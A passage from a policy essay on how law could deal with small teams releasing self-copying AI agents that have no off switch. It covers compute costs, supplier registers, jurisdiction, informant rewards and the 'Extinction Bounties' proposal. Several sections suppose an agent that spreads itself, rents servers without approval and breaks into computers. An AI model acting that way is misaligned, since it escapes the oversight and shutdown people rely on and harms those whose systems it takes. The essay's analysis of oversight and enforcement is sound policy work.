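Chips are improving too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. If the computing power needed also falls tenfold each year, training becomes about 15 times cheaper annually. A training run that costs $100 million today would then cost about $6.7 million in a year, $450,000 in two years and $30,000 in three. If the computing power needed instead halves each year, the run would cost about $3.8 million in three years, still too much for most small teams.

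Small developers may not get the full benefit of improvements in algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of these improvements come from methods that work best at large scale. But a small developer can also copy from a bigger one by training a model on its outputs. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that once one developer has reached a given level of capability, the compute others need to match it falls about 20-fold in the following year. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours halting advanced AI development, and its range of 2-fold to 200-fold is even wider than Epoch AI's.

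A legislature could keep lowering the computing-power threshold, but each cut would regulate more models that are harmless. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that rules based on computing power would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

A small team can skip training by using an existing model. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several measures. A team that downloads one of these open models and builds an agent around it may never come near a training threshold.

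### Checks by suppliers

Even an agent with no off switch needs a computer to run on, and whoever owns that computer can turn it off. Companies that supply computing power to small developers are therefore often easier to regulate than the developers themselves. Few of these companies have a legal duty to ask what a customer is building.

| Supplier | Main relevant duty now | Covered by clause 12 of the UK draft? |
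|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Refuse customers under sanctions | Yes, if it supplies AI computing power |
| Chip supplier | Follow export rules and sanctions | Yes |
| Model host | In the EU, act on notices of illegal content and report suspected threats to life | No |
| Bank or payment firm | Identify customers and report suspected money laundering | No |
| App store | In the EU, collect traders' contact details | No |

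In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs, but it left office without finishing the rule. Even that proposal would not have covered an American team working on a small model. Chip dealers must consider where an export is going, but a shop that sells a graphics card to a local customer doesn't have to ask how the card will be used.

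Model hosts can delete a dangerous model from their websites, which helps most in the first few hours, before many people have copied it. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. App stores matter least, since the small team's agent runs on servers and nobody has to install it on a phone.

Banks have the strongest duties, but they look for the proceeds of crime, and the money an agent earns by translating menus is lawful. If Parliament banned the agent, its income could become criminal property under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, and a bank that suspected this would have to report it. An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet could avoid banks. It would be easier to stop if it held *stablecoins*, tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, because the companies that issue the main ones can freeze them. A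 2025 US law requires American issuers to be able to do this on receiving a lawful order. Freezing the agent's money could shut it down, though a court would still need legal grounds to make the order.

ControlAI's draft bill would require every supplier of computing power to report suspected offences. Clause 12 would also require suppliers designated by the Home Secretary to keep a register of their customers, how much computing power each received and what it was for.

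The register could miss a small team in several ways. The Home Secretary would have to give priority to suppliers with a large share of the national market, so a small hosting company might not be designated. A designated supplier would have to record a customer's purpose only "so far as is known", so it would not have to ask. The clause also covers only chips and systems designed or configured mainly for AI. If the team's agent ran on an ordinary rented server and sent its questions to another company's model, the server's owner would have nothing to register.

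On a literal reading, the Home Secretary could extend the clause by regulation to any essential input measurable by quantity, which might include money. But more reporting does not guarantee more attention to each report. British banks and other businesses already send the National Crime Agency more than 800,000 reports of suspicious activity a year. A cloud company that feared a penalty might report every customer whose website mentioned autonomous agents, and the report on the small team could be overlooked among thousands of others.

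Barnett would prefer governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead. That would keep more of the chips in data centres, where the supplier could cut off a customer's access. It would also make small developers depend on a few large companies, some of which compete with them.

### Teams abroad

In May 2000 a computer worm spread around the world in emails headed "ILOVEYOU" and infected millions of machines. Investigators traced it to Onel de Guzman, a former computing student in Manila whose college had rejected his thesis proposal for a program to steal passwords. The Philippines had no law against releasing a worm. Prosecutors brought charges under a law on credit cards and similar devices, then dropped them. The country passed a computer crime law that June, but it could not apply to what he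 had already done.

The United States could not extradite de Guzman either, because extradition usually requires *dual criminality*, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. If only Britain banned building uncontrollable AI, a developer in another country generally could not be extradited for it. Some countries, including Russia and China, don't extradite their own citizens at all. Close allies sometimes refuse too. In 2018 the High Court in London blocked the extradition to the US of Lauri Love, whom American prosecutors accused of hacking government computers. Its reasons included his health and the fact that he could be tried in England.

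Clause 38 of the UK draft would limit the proposed offences to activities carried out in the UK, including work done partly abroad if a "substantial part" of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the UK. A founder in London who rented servers in Iceland would probably be covered, since the planning and coding happened in London. So would a founder in Belgrade who ran the project on servers in Manchester. A team that did everything in Belgrade would commit no offence under the bill, even if its agent's main victims were British.

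An agent that moves by itself makes this harder. Suppose the Belgrade team's agent is powerful enough for the bill to forbid it, and it rents a server in Manchester without anyone's approval. Prosecutors could argue that the team caused the agent to operate in Britain because it built the agent to spread. The team would reply that it did all its work abroad and never chose Manchester. If the agent broke into British computers, the Computer Misuse Act would be simpler to use because it can apply to attacks from abroad. Prosecutors would still have to prove the team's state of mind.

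The government raised a broader objection in September 2026, when it opposed the amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). It also argued that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere" (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that a UK kill switch would do little to protect people from superintelligence built in the US.

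The UK's limited jurisdiction is a strong objection to relying on a British off switch against a foreign superintelligence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that American and Chinese firms, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The objection is weaker against emergency powers over a small team's agent. If half of the agent's copies were running in British data centres, turning those off might give other countries time to find the rest. The objection does not apply to a British team that has not yet released anything, just as Britain can ban computer viruses even though people also write them elsewhere.

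The government has not ruled out further powers. The AI minister wrote to the committee's chair on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). A year earlier, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had warned that the government lacked the powers it needed to intervene in an AI crisis (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*).

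A treaty would help most with extradition, because every member would have to make the same conduct a crime. Clause 32 of the UK draft would oblige the government to seek such a treaty. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence. They might agree sooner on restricting small teams, since a government gains little from a stranger's uncontrollable agent. But Russia has long tolerated ransomware gangs that attack foreigners, so some governments might shelter these developers as well.

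### Defendants without names or money

A victim who doesn't know who released an agent can still start a lawsuit. English courts can make orders against "persons unknown", and since *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise* (1974) they have been able to order an innocent company to identify a wrongdoer who used its services. A cloud provider might have to hand over a small team's payment details. But the person asking for the order must show that there was a legal wrong, and building an agent without an off switch is not yet a legal wrong.

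Authorities can sometimes act on the computers involved without finding the person responsible. In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's email software, without first asking the owners. Officials could use a similar warrant against an AI agent that had broken into other people's computers. If copies of the agent were running on rented servers, asking the server companies to shut them down might be enough, provided that somebody could find all the copies.

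A victim who finds the developer may still go uncompensated because the developer can't pay. The threat of damages also gives a developer too little reason to be careful once the possible harm exceeds what it can pay. For a large company, that takes a catastrophe, but a fairly ordinary hack can do more harm than a team with $50,000 can cover. Large fines have the same weakness. Prison doesn't depend on the defendant's wealth, which is one reason to use criminal law against people who can't pay.

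Compulsory insurance could help if server companies had to see proof of insurance before hosting a self-copying agent. An insurer would probably demand an off switch or charge a premium a small team couldn't afford. AI companies could pay into a fund for victims of developers who ignored the rule, as British motor insurers do for victims of uninsured drivers. Careful companies would then be paying for harm caused by uninsured developers.

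### Whether punishment teaches silence

Punishing declarations could also make small developers harder to find. The *concealment objection* runs like this:

1. A public declaration warns the authorities about a dangerous project.
2. If declaring brings punishment, some developers will keep quiet.
3. Many of them will carry on building.
4. The authorities won't learn about those projects in time by other means.
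5. The harm from the missed warnings will be greater than the harm that punishment prevents.

If all five are true, punishing declarations makes uncontrollable AI more likely.

The first premise is true of sincere declarations, but a declaration about a project that doesn't exist wastes officials' time. Even a sincere warning is useful only if somebody can act on it, and a British official who reads the small team's website today can do little except ask the team to reconsider.

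The second premise is plausible, although silence makes it harder to attract customers and investors. A team selling an agent that no government can censor has to tell customers about that feature, and a founder seeking investment has to describe the plan. The developers of Samourai Wallet and Ooki DAO made damaging statements even though their businesses were obvious targets for regulators. People who depend less on customers or investors would find it easier to keep quiet.

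A developer who can't advertise a plan to build uncontrollable AI may fail to attract the money or colleagues the project needs. But secrecy hardly hinders a developer who can do the work alone with a downloaded model, and falling prices will put more developers in that position.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the size of the project. A large company has thousands of employees who might talk, and its data centres are hard to hide. A person working alone may leave no trace except a card payment to a hosting company. A small group can also keep a secret, as He Jiankui's colleagues did about his gene-editing experiment.

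Nobody has the evidence to settle the fifth premise. It is most convincing against a law that punishes the declaration, because such a law would discourage developers from revealing their plans without making any agent safer. A law against building the agent would also encourage silence, since prosecutors could use the declaration as evidence, but it would let them stop the work. Every criminal law gives offenders a reason not to confess, so that effect alone is a poor reason to reject this one.

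### Warnings, leniency and rewards

Officials could respond to a declaration by visiting the team instead of prosecuting it. They could ask what the agent does, explain the law and help the team add a way to stop it. Britain has tried similarly mild measures against people who pay websites to knock other computers offline. From late 2017, the National Crime Agency used online adverts to tell young people who searched for these services that such attacks were illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones continued to rise. The adverts worked by telling people that the attacks were already a crime, so officials would have less to say to a team whose project was lawful.

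Monitoring could also lead some developers to hide their work, though probably fewer than the threat of prison would. It should be limited to people who are building something. In *Catt v United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found that police had violated an elderly peace campaigner's right to privacy by keeping records of his attendance at protests. Someone who only writes essays would have a similar complaint if police kept a file on the essays.

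The self-reporting scheme in clause 23 of the UK draft partly answers the concealment objection. Clause 23(4) would reduce the liability of someone who gave useful information about another person's offence before coming under investigation themselves, so a member of a small team would have a reason to report the others. The scheme mainly protects people who report accidents, and that protection would not help a team that meant to build an unstoppable agent.

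Competition authorities use the same idea against companies that secretly fix prices. After the US Justice Department promised automatic immunity in 1993 to the first company to report a cartel before an investigation began, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Each cartel member has to worry that another will confess first, a pressure that doesn't apply to a developer working alone.

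Clause 24 would protect whistleblowers through anonymous channels, immunity for those who had acted in good faith and tried to prevent breaches, and criminal penalties for retaliation. It offers no rewards, whereas the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases worth more than $1 million. A percentage of a small team's assets would be too small to attract informants, so the state would have to fund the reward. The US government did this in 2021, offering up to $10 million for information about the leaders of the DarkSide ransomware gang.

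### Extinction bounties

A website called Extinction Bounties proposes much larger rewards. A statute would set enormous fines for activities that threaten humanity, such as training a more powerful AI model. Anyone in the world who supplied evidence leading to a conviction would receive the fine directly from the convicted person. The site compares this to the SEC's whistleblower programme, although the SEC pays its awards from a public fund. Developers would buy insurance against the fines, and insurers would watch their clients closely to avoid payouts.

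Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* describes chips and co-workers as "heat signatures" that would reveal a project. Its aim is for people in AI laboratories to wonder whether they can trust their colleagues, and it suggests that a fine equal to all the money in the world might be lenient.

The proposed bounty system has an advantage over ordinary policing because a colleague is far more likely than a detective to know what a secret team is doing. Foreign informants could also earn bounties. But the system would work best against large companies, which can pay fines and buy insurance. A small team with $50,000 can pay a bounty of at most $50,000. The site implies that uninsured laboratory staff would face life in prison, which might deter the team but would not fund a bounty. Bounties would also give developers another reason to work alone and tell no one.

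False reports are the most serious risk. If a successful accuser is paid the full $100 million fine, an invented accusation with a 1% chance of success is worth $1 million on average. Suppose a million people work with AI and 100 of them are building something forbidden. Informants report 60 of the guilty and one in every 200 of the innocent, or about 5,000 innocent people. If courts convict 95% of the guilty people reported and 1% of the innocent ones, they will convict 57 guilty people and 50 innocent ones. Paying only after a conviction does not solve this, since accusers then have a strong incentive to make false evidence convincing.

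Something similar happened in eighteenth-century London, where the state paid at least £40 for the conviction of a robber. Stephen MacDaniel's gang lured men into robberies or framed them, then collected the rewards, and some of these men were hanged. In 1951 Parliament abolished most of the remaining laws that let private informers sue for a share of a penalty.

The site says insurance would protect ordinary software engineers from false accusations. Insurers would pay for good lawyers, but they would pass the cost on to every engineer, and an uninsured engineer would be easy to frame. The site also suggests leaving the details of the offence "a little fuzzy", which would make a false accusation harder to disprove.

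A safer scheme would pay a fixed sum from public funds, perhaps $200,000, for independently confirmed evidence of a precisely defined act, such as releasing a self-copying agent with no means of stopping it. Knowingly making a false report would be a crime. The sum would be enough to tempt a member of a four-person team but far less likely than $100 million to attract professional accusers.
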